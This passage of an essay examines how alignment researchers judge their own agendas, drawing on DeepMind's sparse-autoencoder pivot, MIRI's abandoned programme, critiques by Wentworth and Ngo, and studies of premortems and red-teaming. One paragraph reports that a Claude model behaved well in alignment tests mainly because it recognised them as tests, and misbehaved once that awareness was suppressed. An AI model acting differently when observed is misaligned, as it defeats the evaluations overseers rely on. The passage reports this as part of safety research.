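Good feedback doesn't seem to be enough for good judgment. The NeurIPS authors had a published base rate and, in many cases, years of past decisions to learn from, yet they made the largest error that anyone has clearly measured here. The psychologists did much better, but they were responding to strong evidence about other people's work, while the NeurIPS authors were predicting how their own would fare before any evidence had arrived. A researcher who makes a claim about her own work's impact is also judging it before the evidence arrives, but she won't get a decision in four months as the NeurIPS authors did.

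| Source | What people judged | Quality of feedback or evidence | Size of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Whether reviewers would accept their own paper | Clear but noisy, within four months | Large: a median of 70 per cent against 25.8 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Which of their own papers was better | Noisy | Probably small: 66 per cent agreement with reviewers |
| McDiarmid | Whether a published finding was real | Very clear | Moderate: 28 per cent where the model advised 5, and 80 where it advised 97, with little sign of motive |
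| Sarafoglou and colleagues | Whether religious people report higher well-being | Clear, with nearly all teams agreeing | None detected, in a weak test |
| Borjas and Breznau | How immigration affects support for social programmes | No agreed answer | Disputed: a gap of 0.085, or none |
| Munder and colleagues | How a favoured therapy compares with a rival | Measured outcomes, but no blinding of therapists | Moderate association, cause disputed |
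| No study yet | How much an agenda reduces risk | Almost none | Unknown |

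## What alignment researchers' changes of course show

Without a study of how accurately alignment researchers rate their own agendas, the closest evidence is what they did when an agenda disappointed them. Linch Zhang, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, predicted that if motivated reasoning is common in a community, people who check its impact estimates will find errors that favour the conclusion wanted by the organisation that made the estimate. Zhang also predicted that more careful re-analyses will usually lower the estimated impact.

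Zhang found several examples among effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had published a list of its most successful cases, and some of the people in them later told a researcher that it had played a significantly smaller role than it claimed. A critic of Animal Charity Evaluators found errors that mostly made the charities look better. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year for future donations at a time when similar organisations were estimating 10 to 20 per cent. It also assumed that 5 per cent of its members would drop out each year. If each member gives the same sum every year, these figures make a pledge worth

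1 / (1 − 0.95/1.035) ≈ 12.2

years of donations. With a discount rate of 10 per cent it would be worth 7.3, so this one choice raised the estimate by two-thirds.

Zhang called the argument half-baked and admitted to choosing examples out of a desire to find motivated reasoning. None of the examples concerns an alignment agenda. Both predictions could also come true without motivated reasoning, because the optimizer's curse inflates honest groups' estimates too. A better test would be to compare the errors a group made before it committed to a project with those it made afterwards.

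Alignment researchers have published few estimates that anyone could check in this way, but some have explained publicly why they changed course.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent this list using only a few entries from a much longer dictionary, and to rebuild the list from those entries. They hope each entry, called a latent, will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

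In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team hoped the method would eventually make any activation readable, which would have made much of interpretability easier.

For much of that year, the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of latents. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful, or what a smaller error implied about the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Neel Nanda called these metrics pretty mediocre and said he hadn't learnt much in the first half of 2024.

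The team then tried using autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users even when they included a jailbreak, or wording that tricks a model into helping anyway. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in 2025, trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

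The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They thought a detector limited to a few latents would have to rely on the real concept and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They found the opposite. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 999 times in 1,000. A detector using about 20 latents matched the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and one using a single latent couldn't fit the training data.

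After the first disappointing results, the team wondered whether the comparison had been unfair, since they hadn't trained the autoencoders on the model's own conversations. This doubt resembled the motivated scepticism that Taber and Lodge found in their students. But the team tested it by retraining the autoencoders in several ways, and when this closed only about half the gap, they accepted the result. People who want a method to work may be the best placed to find out whether it has had a fair trial, as long as they stop making excuses for it once it has.

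Smith and colleagues had several possible excuses for the autoencoders' failure to beat the linear probe. They pointed out that harmful intent might not be a simple concept, or that better training might fix the autoencoders. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. The autoencoders had also helped them notice that all the questions in their training data were harmless, and correcting this had probably helped the linear probe too.

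They thought their own result too weak to justify a change of direction, but other projects had also reported disappointing results for probing, for steering models and for making them forget things. If each of these four results was 1.5 times as likely in a world where autoencoders wouldn't transform the field, someone who began at 50 per cent should now give them a chance of

1 / (1 + 1.5⁴) ≈ 0.16

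or 16 per cent.

The four results weren't fully independent, however. The other probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), had Nanda and Rajamanoharan from the DeepMind team among its co-authors. If the two probing results count as one, the chance is 23 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues also deserve some credit for revising their own views. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their new results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

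The DeepMind team gave research on autoencoders lower priority in 2025. Its members suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, though they didn't think it was useless.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its wider move from complete reverse-engineering to proxy tasks. The team was disappointed by how little the ambitious work had achieved, both its own and other people's. It would now choose problems that mattered for safety, try the simplest methods first, and set time limits on exploratory work.

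They were impressed by much cruder work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, had never misbehaved in its alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference while it ran. This partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The field's years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method.

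The team also admitted to a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying. It thought that other interpretability researchers shared this bias and that the bias often leads to poor decisions. The admission is useful evidence because researchers have little to gain by making it, but it doesn't show that the bias caused the lost year. People with no particular fondness for autoencoders could also have lost a year if they couldn't tell from their score that the method was failing.

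The team also lost less by changing direction than many researchers would. Its members kept their jobs and most of their skills, and they describe the new approach as a natural one for people with their training. It is a little convenient that the best remaining work suited the same people after the original theory of change failed. But they did consider that it might not, since they advise readers whose projects don't need interpretability skills to consider doing something else.

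Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. He didn't want people to conclude that the field should shrink drastically. To use invented numbers, a 5 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50 per cent chance of one worth 10. A researcher can therefore change his mind completely about how his field will help and still think it just as valuable as before. He may be right, but his change of mind is then weaker evidence that he would accept a lower estimate of the field's overall value.

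### Critics and defenders

Hendrycks thinks the outcome was entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It thanks Rohin Shah, a colleague, for having been right about many of its new conclusions well before the rest of the team, and lists several others who had made the same points.

Some people therefore foresaw the problem, but that doesn't mean the team should have listened to them at the time. Arb Research counted about 70 agendas, and probably most of them have a critic who expects them to fail, so when one fails, somebody will usually have predicted it. To know whose warnings deserved attention, the team would have needed to know how often the same critics had been wrong about other agendas.

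The size of the investment in autoencoders may have made warnings about them easier to dismiss. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider expected the bad news to be overblown, because about half of mechanistic interpretability used autoencoders and it seemed unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. This reasoning is sensible if each of them had examined the method independently, but much weaker if many had joined because others already had.

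Some of the field's successes also look less impressive now. When teams competed to find a flaw planted in a model, one group that had an autoencoder won easily. But one of the researchers behind the exercise later reported that semantic search, which looks through text for passages with similar meanings, also worked well for this task. He concluded from results like this that the success had been weaker evidence for autoencoders than people had thought, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than they had thought. The original result was correct, but nobody could tell how much it supported the agenda until someone had tried the simpler method.

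The ambitious programme still has defenders. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* likens the new approach to keeping two scoreboards, one for understanding models and one for improving some measurable result. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work that their rivals don't. The essay warns that if funders and colleagues judge both groups only by the measurable result, they may drop work that improves understanding of the model but doesn't immediately beat a simple method.

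This is a fair objection to judging interpretability by a single contest, though Google DeepMind's team doesn't quite do that. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time, and it still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. But the essay also describes the ambitious programme as a bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can fully specify in advance. No experiment could count against such a bet, so its supporters would need another way to recognise that it had failed.

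Other defenders make more limited claims. In 2025 Amodei still hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Richard Ngo wrote in 2026 that some parts of the field might lead to a scientific revolution. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who is scathing about most of the field, thought interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Someone could accept all of these claims and still advise a new researcher to work on something else.

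### MIRI's failed programme and the agenda that outlived it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered alignment research, had to judge its own work with less feedback than DeepMind's team. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on the usual methods of machine learning, and it later said it had gone "all-in" on this work. It kept most of the results private. At the end of 2019 it said it had made steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

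A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or they had done the work badly. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought they had. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the project, and the rest moved to different experiments.

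MIRI abandoned a research programme that had been its biggest focus for several years. The organisation expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Its leaders told donors about the failure before they had a new plan, and put off their usual winter fundraiser until they had one. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could inspect the work, so the leaders could easily have asked for another two years if sunk costs had dominated their thinking.

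MIRI's leaders may have found it easier to admit failure because it fitted their well-known belief that alignment was extremely hard. They added that losing hope in their own programme had not made them less pessimistic about everyone else's. That makes sense if the problem was too hard. But Soares conceded that the theory might have been flawed, and researchers who have backed a flawed theory for three years have some reason to doubt their judgment of other people's theories.

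During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural houses where they lived and worked together. MIRI credits this arrangement with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was dropping the 2017 programme. Perhaps the new routine helped them face the problem, though three years of slow progress might have led them to the same decision if they had stayed in Berkeley.

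MIRI's later leaders have tried to make changes of course easier. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI cited the advice to "keep your identity small" and said it should drop any of its old beliefs or strategies that turned out to be wrong. Staff at an organisation that defines itself by its goal have less reason to defend a particular method, although many will still have built their own reputations on one.

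In its 2020 statement, MIRI said it was scaling back the programme it had begun in 2017. It continued some of its older work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. But according to one researcher whom MIRI had supported, many people concluded from its apparent surrender that every approach of this type was doomed. People can defer to a respected group's decision to abandon an agenda as easily as they defer when it recruits for one.

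The researchers who persisted with agent foundations say they did so because any serious approach to alignment will need a theory of agents, and because scientific theories can apply far beyond the cases that inspired them, whereas engineering fixes may fail on a new kind of system. Ngo adds that a subject can look hopelessly messy until somebody finds a simple theory of it.

That is a reason to keep looking, but it applies equally to fields where no simple theory exists. A critic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Another complained that researchers in this area lack reliable feedback on whether their mathematics is leading to anything useful.

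One researcher who joined agent foundations very early, and is cited for the main result of one of its better-known papers, doesn't think the field has much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. He calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He has strong reasons to say the opposite. He also loves the work and intends to keep doing it, so he is a rare example of someone who has separated his enjoyment of an agenda from his estimate of its impact.

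### Wentworth's diagnosis: searching under the streetlight

DeepMind's team and MIRI explained what had gone wrong with particular programmes. Wentworth wrote a postmortem of the whole field. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks they work on easy problems instead of the ones that stand in the way of humanity's survival.

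Part of his explanation involves no bias. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI policy. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results and gets more funding. This effect could be strong even if nobody fools themselves. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second give up. After three years about 13 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones, so 85 per cent of the remaining researchers are doing easy work.

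Wentworth's other explanation does involve motivated reasoning. A third imaginary researcher, Carol, glimpses the hard part of her problem, sees no way to begin, and flinches away to something easier. She then finds a justification for the switch, and if someone argues her out of it, she finds another. Wentworth suggests recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, because he believes they can see how to start on hard problems and so won't flinch.

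Several of Wentworth's readers objected. One thought he was far too confident that debate was a dead end, and suspected that theorists often give up at the first apparent obstacle. Another guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with hard problems as by avoiding them, and pointed to agendas from 2018 that had made little progress. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong about that.

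Wentworth had blamed the field's recruitment problems on university clubs full of fairly ordinary undergraduates. This was one of his few checkable claims, and a reader familiar with MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 per cent of its recent participants were undergraduates. The error made the problem look more like the one Wentworth wanted to solve. This fits the pattern Zhang predicted, although a single error could easily do so by chance.

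No one has tested whether researchers flinch. Wentworth acknowledges that he is guessing at what other people are thinking and that they would call his account unfair. His story of Alice and Bob is more persuasive, because differences in who stays and who leaves could produce much the same field even if no one flinched.

### Ngo's diagnosis: convenient arguments about impact

Ngo's evidence includes his own career. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI, and he has since turned against the kind of alignment research that AI companies do. In *What just happened?*, part of a 2026 retrospective, he writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted strongly against an article critical of such companies. He thinks he did so because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI, and he is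 now horrified by it. Few people volunteer such things about themselves, though his present opinions may have influenced his memory of his old motives.

Ngo's main argument is that the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which her work makes it safer. She may then concentrate on the scenarios that suit her, particularly if her job depends on them. His leading example is an argument that some alignment researchers gave for speeding up AI. They argued that if developers hold back now, easy improvements will go unused until somebody makes them all at once, which would be more dangerous. People used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness. Ngo points out that speeding up every input leaves nothing to slow progress later.

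Ngo applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all developed it for language models, and it helped make chatbots popular products. Some of these researchers had argued that language models were safer than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Since they then added reinforcement learning to language models, he concludes that the argument was probably insincere. That conclusion goes too far, because someone could sincerely fear systems that learn all their goals by trial and error but accept a small amount of such training in a model that has learnt mostly from human writing.

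Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Ngo cites an experiment in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learnt from examples. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, replied that the smaller model had probably learnt to give answers those particular judges liked. The method's developers have a reason to play down an effect they may regret, and Ngo's case is stronger if the effect was large, so an outsider would do better to look for a comparison with judges who had no part in the training.

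Ngo has also publicly withdrawn one of his accusations after readers sent him more evidence. He had claimed that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up AI research, a mistake that favoured his thesis.

Some readers offered simpler explanations. One suggested that alignment researchers advanced AI's abilities more than its safety because abilities are much easier to advance, in which case the result would have been similar no matter how honestly they had reasoned. Another reader thought that many people would still consider Anthropic's existence good for the world, since a different leading company might have done less alignment work.

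A researcher from the group ACS described the drawbacks of following Ngo's advice. In early 2023, the group noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable, but it published none of them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff, and it received almost no credit for holding back. If such groups shrink while less cautious ones grow, the field will increasingly consist of people who believe that advancing AI is compatible with safety, even if none of them adopted that belief because it was convenient.

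Wentworth and Ngo agree that alignment researchers have drifted away from fundamental questions. Wentworth blames their habit of choosing work that gives them visible progress, while Ngo blames their habit of reasoning too cleverly about consequences. DeepMind's team has nearly the opposite worry, that researchers like elegant work too much and don't check enough whether it is useful.

All three diagnoses can explain the year spent on sparse autoencoders. The method was elegant, it produced a score that went up, and researchers could tell a hopeful story about its eventual impact. Because the failure fits all three so well, it can't help much in choosing between them. Yet their advice conflicts, since DeepMind's team wants researchers to rely more on measurable tasks and Wentworth thinks such tasks are part of what draws people away from the hard problems. Each diagnosis also recommends the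 kind of work its author prefers. That is a reason to give little weight to how confident the authors sound, though it isn't evidence against any of the diagnoses.

### Quiet exits, missing failures and missing surveys

These stories come from an unusual sample of alignment researchers. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for writing about his change of direction, saying that most people change direction quietly. People who publish an explanation have usually found something else to do and an account of events they can accept. Researchers who left in embarrassment, or who still defend an agenda they privately doubt, are missing from the sample.

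Quiet exits can even make an agenda look healthier. Suppose ten researchers rate their agenda 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 19, for an average of 14.5. After a bad year, each lowers their rating by one point, and the three now at 11 or below leave. The remaining seven give an average rating of 15. A visitor who asks the agenda's members for their ratings each year would find that average confidence had risen, even though all ten researchers had become less optimistic.

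Hindsight affects how people judge the cases that do become public. People now describe the reconstruction score as an obviously poor guide because the method disappointed them. If autoencoders had beaten the linear probe, the same year of work would probably look like patient groundwork.

There is also no record of agendas that researchers dropped too early. DeepMind's team admits that it is extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental flaws from fixable ones. If two more years of work would have fixed sparse autoencoders, but nobody does that work, the decision to stop will always look right. Arb Research's "Graveyard" shows which agendas are inactive, but not which ones researchers were right to abandon. It is therefore easier to find examples of researchers who persisted too long, because their agendas left evidence of failure, than of researchers who gave up too soon on agendas that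 would have worked.

A survey could avoid some of these problems, but there doesn't seem to be a published one that compares how alignment researchers rate their own agenda with how other researchers rate it. A single survey would be hard to interpret, because self-selection alone would make members more favourable than outsiders. Surveying the same people every year, starting before they choose an agenda, would be more useful. If the gap between members and outsiders widens as members invest more, and those who know the most unpublished results don't account for the change, motivated reasoning becomes a better explanation than self-selection. The organisers would have to keep surveying people who leave the agenda, because otherwise the average could rise just as it did among the seven who stayed.

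## Red-teaming a theory of change

Most of the researchers who explained why they changed direction had spent a year or more on the work before a disappointing result persuaded them. Red-teaming, which means assigning someone to look for faults in a plan or argument, is meant to reveal such problems sooner. A researcher can do some of it alone in an afternoon, although her hopes for the plan can still bias her judgment.

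### What one person can do

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. Taber and Lodge told their students to set their feelings aside, but the committed ones still favoured their own side. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test a first impression of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite possibility or gave them material that made it hard to overlook. This corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments tested people straight away, so they don't show whether anyone keeps up the habit.

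Suppose the invented researcher's method finds seven of ten planted goals, and she thinks the test was a good one. She can ask whether she would still think so if it had found only two. If she would have objected that the ten models were too small, that objection also applies to the result of seven.

Another exercise is the premortem, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on the exercise thin. In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, later described this as a 30 per cent improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons, but Collins points out that the original experimenters hadn't assessed whether the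 reasons were good.

Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed, a technique called a premortem, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence on the quality of the risks identified. They gave teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. An expert panel judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and more of the surprises that had occurred in the real case behind the scenario.

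Most of the other studies measure confidence, but lower confidence is an improvement only if the person was overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging such exercises by calibration instead, meaning whether things a person calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time.

Premortems can also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed their imagined failures on outside causes, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than anyone else to improve their results. Alignment researchers have plausible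 outside causes to name, such as "powerful AI came too soon" and "the companies ignored us." Both may turn out to be true, but a researcher who lists only those has not yet asked whether her method works. She could require herself to list at least as many reasons that concern her own choices.

She probably shouldn't ask herself for too many ways her agenda could fail. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam, and found that the effect of listing them depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. It is less clear whether she should do the exercise with others. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference between people who did it alone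 and people who did it in groups, but with 43 students they could easily have missed one.

In a remark quoted by the education writer David Didau, Kahneman says that a premortem generally leads people to adjust a plan rather than abandon it. That makes it more useful for improving an agenda than for deciding whether to keep it.

The effects of training might last longer than those of a single exercise. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had 243 people either play a detective game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game led players into biased judgments and then showed them how biased each one had been. Scores for confirmation bias fell by about 1.1 standard deviations immediately after the game and were still 0.6 lower eight weeks later. For the video, the drops were 0.4 and 0.3. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much people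 would have improved just by taking a similar test again.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the same game on 290 business students in Paris, who didn't know they were being tested. In an ordinary class, the students had to decide whether to enter a car race or withdraw. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and only someone who compared two separate graphs would see that the engine was almost sure to fail in the cold. Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had. (Some copies of the article call this a 29 per cent reduction, but it is 19.)

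The students picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, the gap persisted among those who trained within a day or so of the case. Students who had trained about seven weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained 11 days earlier, but there were only 57 of them. More than half of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The training may help through its practice and personal feedback, since the psychologists in McDiarmid's study who considered themselves experts on these biases updated no better than their colleagues.

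### Putting a chain in front of critics

Next she needs other people to estimate the four steps of her chain, and she should tighten the wording before they see it. "Developers run it" could mean that one company tries it once or that every company uses it before every release. A critic who assumes the stricter meaning will give a lower number without actually disagreeing with her. She should also state that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and settle in advance how long the exercise will take and who will decide how to act on the results.

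Then she gives the critics the four statements without her numbers. People's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less swayed by it. That is a useful trick for a critic who has already seen the author's figure, but it only reduces the effect, and hiding the figure costs nothing. Suppose three critics reply as follows:

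| Step | Researcher | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Critics' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on present models | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Works on much more capable models | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Developers run it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Catches a dangerous model and the developer acts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole chain | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

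The critics' median estimates match hers for the technical steps, which she knows best, but are half of hers for each step after she hands over the tool. This lowers the estimated probability that the whole chain succeeds from 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

She next looks for the step with the widest range of plausible estimates, because the estimates are multiplied together and the one that could change by the largest factor could change the result most. Including her own figures, the estimates for present models range from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4. Those for the last step range from 0.1 to 0.4, a factor of four. Another month of testing present models would therefore settle very little, even if she would enjoy the work. She would learn more by finding out what developers did when their own safety tests gave warnings in the past. Adoption may be the easiest step to investigate, because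 she can ask the people who would have to run the tool how fast it must be and how many false alarms they would tolerate.

She also has to ask whether a simpler method or another group would achieve the same result without her. Google DeepMind's team learnt why this matters when a linear probe beat its autoencoders. If a simple probe would catch two-thirds of the dangerous models her method would catch, her method adds only a third of the benefit, and even her own figure of 6 per cent falls to 2.

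Finally, the researcher should write down her estimates from before and after the exercise, the critics' estimates, the reason for each change, and what she will do differently. Without this record, she may remember only that some clever people looked at her agenda and that it survived.

### Why the lower number may be wrong

The critics' estimates for the whole chain range from 0.3 to 5 per cent, so the 1.5 per cent figure is uncertain, and being unwelcome doesn't make it more accurate. A researcher who had asked only critic C would have concluded that she was nearly right.

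The critics may also have made a particular mistake with the adoption step. Suppose critic B thinks that developers would run the tool with a probability of 0.5 if it worked on more capable models, and 0.14 if it didn't. He agrees with the researcher that it has a 0.3 chance of working. If he forgets to assume success and simply asks himself whether developers will run the tool, he gets

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.25

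which is exactly half of her figure, although they agree about everything. He has counted his doubts about the technology twice. She can catch this by asking him to imagine that the tool has just passed its tests on the most capable models, and then to estimate again.

Critics can also be too pessimistic because fault-finding was what someone asked them to do. They go through the steps she wrote down and look for ways each could fail, and nobody has asked them for routes she left out. Perhaps an outside evaluator would run the tool if the developers refused. If that has a 20 per cent chance of happening when developers don't run it, the step rises from 0.25 to

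0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4

provided that the developers would take an outsider's warning equally seriously. And she may know more than her critics. If her estimate for adoption rests on conversations with people at three companies and theirs rests on general cynicism, hers deserves more weight, though cynics about companies have a decent record.

Calibration is the right standard here too, but nobody can apply it to the whole chain of steps in a theory of change. Fifty agendas that each had a 6 per cent chance of success would produce three successes on average, and fifty that each had a 1.5 per cent chance would produce fewer than one. Telling these two cases apart would take dozens of finished agendas with known outcomes. A researcher can therefore check her calibration, and her critics', only on questions that resolve soon, such as whether her method will pass its next test.

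If she has no reason to trust either side more, she could take the geometric mean, the natural average for numbers that differ by a factor:

√(0.06 × 0.015) = 0.03

or 3 per cent. The optimizer's curse and her own hopes are reasons to go somewhat lower.

The correction may not change how her agenda ranks against other methods for detecting hidden goals, because most of them also need developers to run them and act on what they find. If the critics are right about developers, the estimates for all of those methods fall by the same factor of four. The halved numbers do count against these methods in a comparison with work that doesn't rely on developers' goodwill, such as drafting laws that would require them to test.

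### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

If everyone around a researcher likes her agenda, she could ask a colleague to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested how well this works. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive, then saw views attributed to three other people but written in advance by the experimenters. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high figure, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had visibly asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments had the same wording in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts.

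The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then compared the number and quality of people's solutions, and this time also varied whether people knew what the advocate really believed. Sincere dissent did better than every version of assigned dissent.

*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, offers the explanation that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. It adds that a sincere dissenter helps even when wrong, because breaking a majority's unanimity frees others to say what they think.

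These were short discussions of an invented case, and assigned criticism does have some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning task. Groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer. In dialectical inquiry, people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debate the two plans. The study compared only these two formal methods, so it can't show how either compares with a sincere critic.

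The researcher should therefore start with people who already doubt her theory of change. The former colleague who published a critique of its second step, and gave that step a probability of 0.2, is a better choice than a friend pretending to hold his view.

### GiveWell's red team

The best-documented case of an organisation red-teaming its own impact estimates is that of GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to the ones it thinks do the most good. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five of its staff spent two weeks on each of its four top charities in 2023. Most of them had little experience of the programmes, so they had less to defend, and better-informed colleagues answered their questions. One to four outside experts also reviewed each case. The team asked how GiveWell could be wrong in either direction, and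 whether it would approach the programme the same way if it were starting that day.

The red teamers found four mistakes and ten matters that needed more work. None of these changed GiveWell's view that its four top charities were among the best available, but it forecast that acting on them would add between $5 million and $40 million of grants in 2024 and prevent a similar amount. A year later, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* put the figures at roughly $37 million added and $20 million prevented, out of about $340 million.

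One mistake was underestimating how many people would get mosquito nets from other sources if GiveWell's campaigns didn't supply them. GiveWell had assumed 5 to 10 per cent. It now estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of young children would sleep under such nets, which makes the campaigns 20 to 25 per cent less cost-effective. This correction changed no grants. Checking figures for deaths and disease against a second source accounted for some $48 million of the $57 million in grants that did change. For example, one database had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and GiveWell put more than $29 million into preventing it there.

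Linch Zhang predicted that re-checking an organisation's impact estimates would mostly turn up errors in its favour. But GiveWell's errors went in both directions, and correcting them added more grants than it removed. One reason may be that GiveWell, unlike a researcher with one agenda, can move its money to another programme and so has no great stake in any single one.

The dollar figures are GiveWell's rough estimates, and they measure how much it changed its mind, not how many more lives the new grants will save. The red team also missed signs of publication bias in an analysis that GiveWell relies on for vitamin A, which somebody pointed out after the team had finished. GiveWell also warned that the findings might lean negative, even though the team had tried to correct for that.

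Alignment researchers can copy GiveWell's procedure more easily than its result. GiveWell gained most from checking the same quantity against a second source. A researcher can check the technical half of her theory of change in a similar way, by having another group test her method on its own models. But she has no second source for checking her predictions of how developers will behave in five years.

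### Adversarial collaboration

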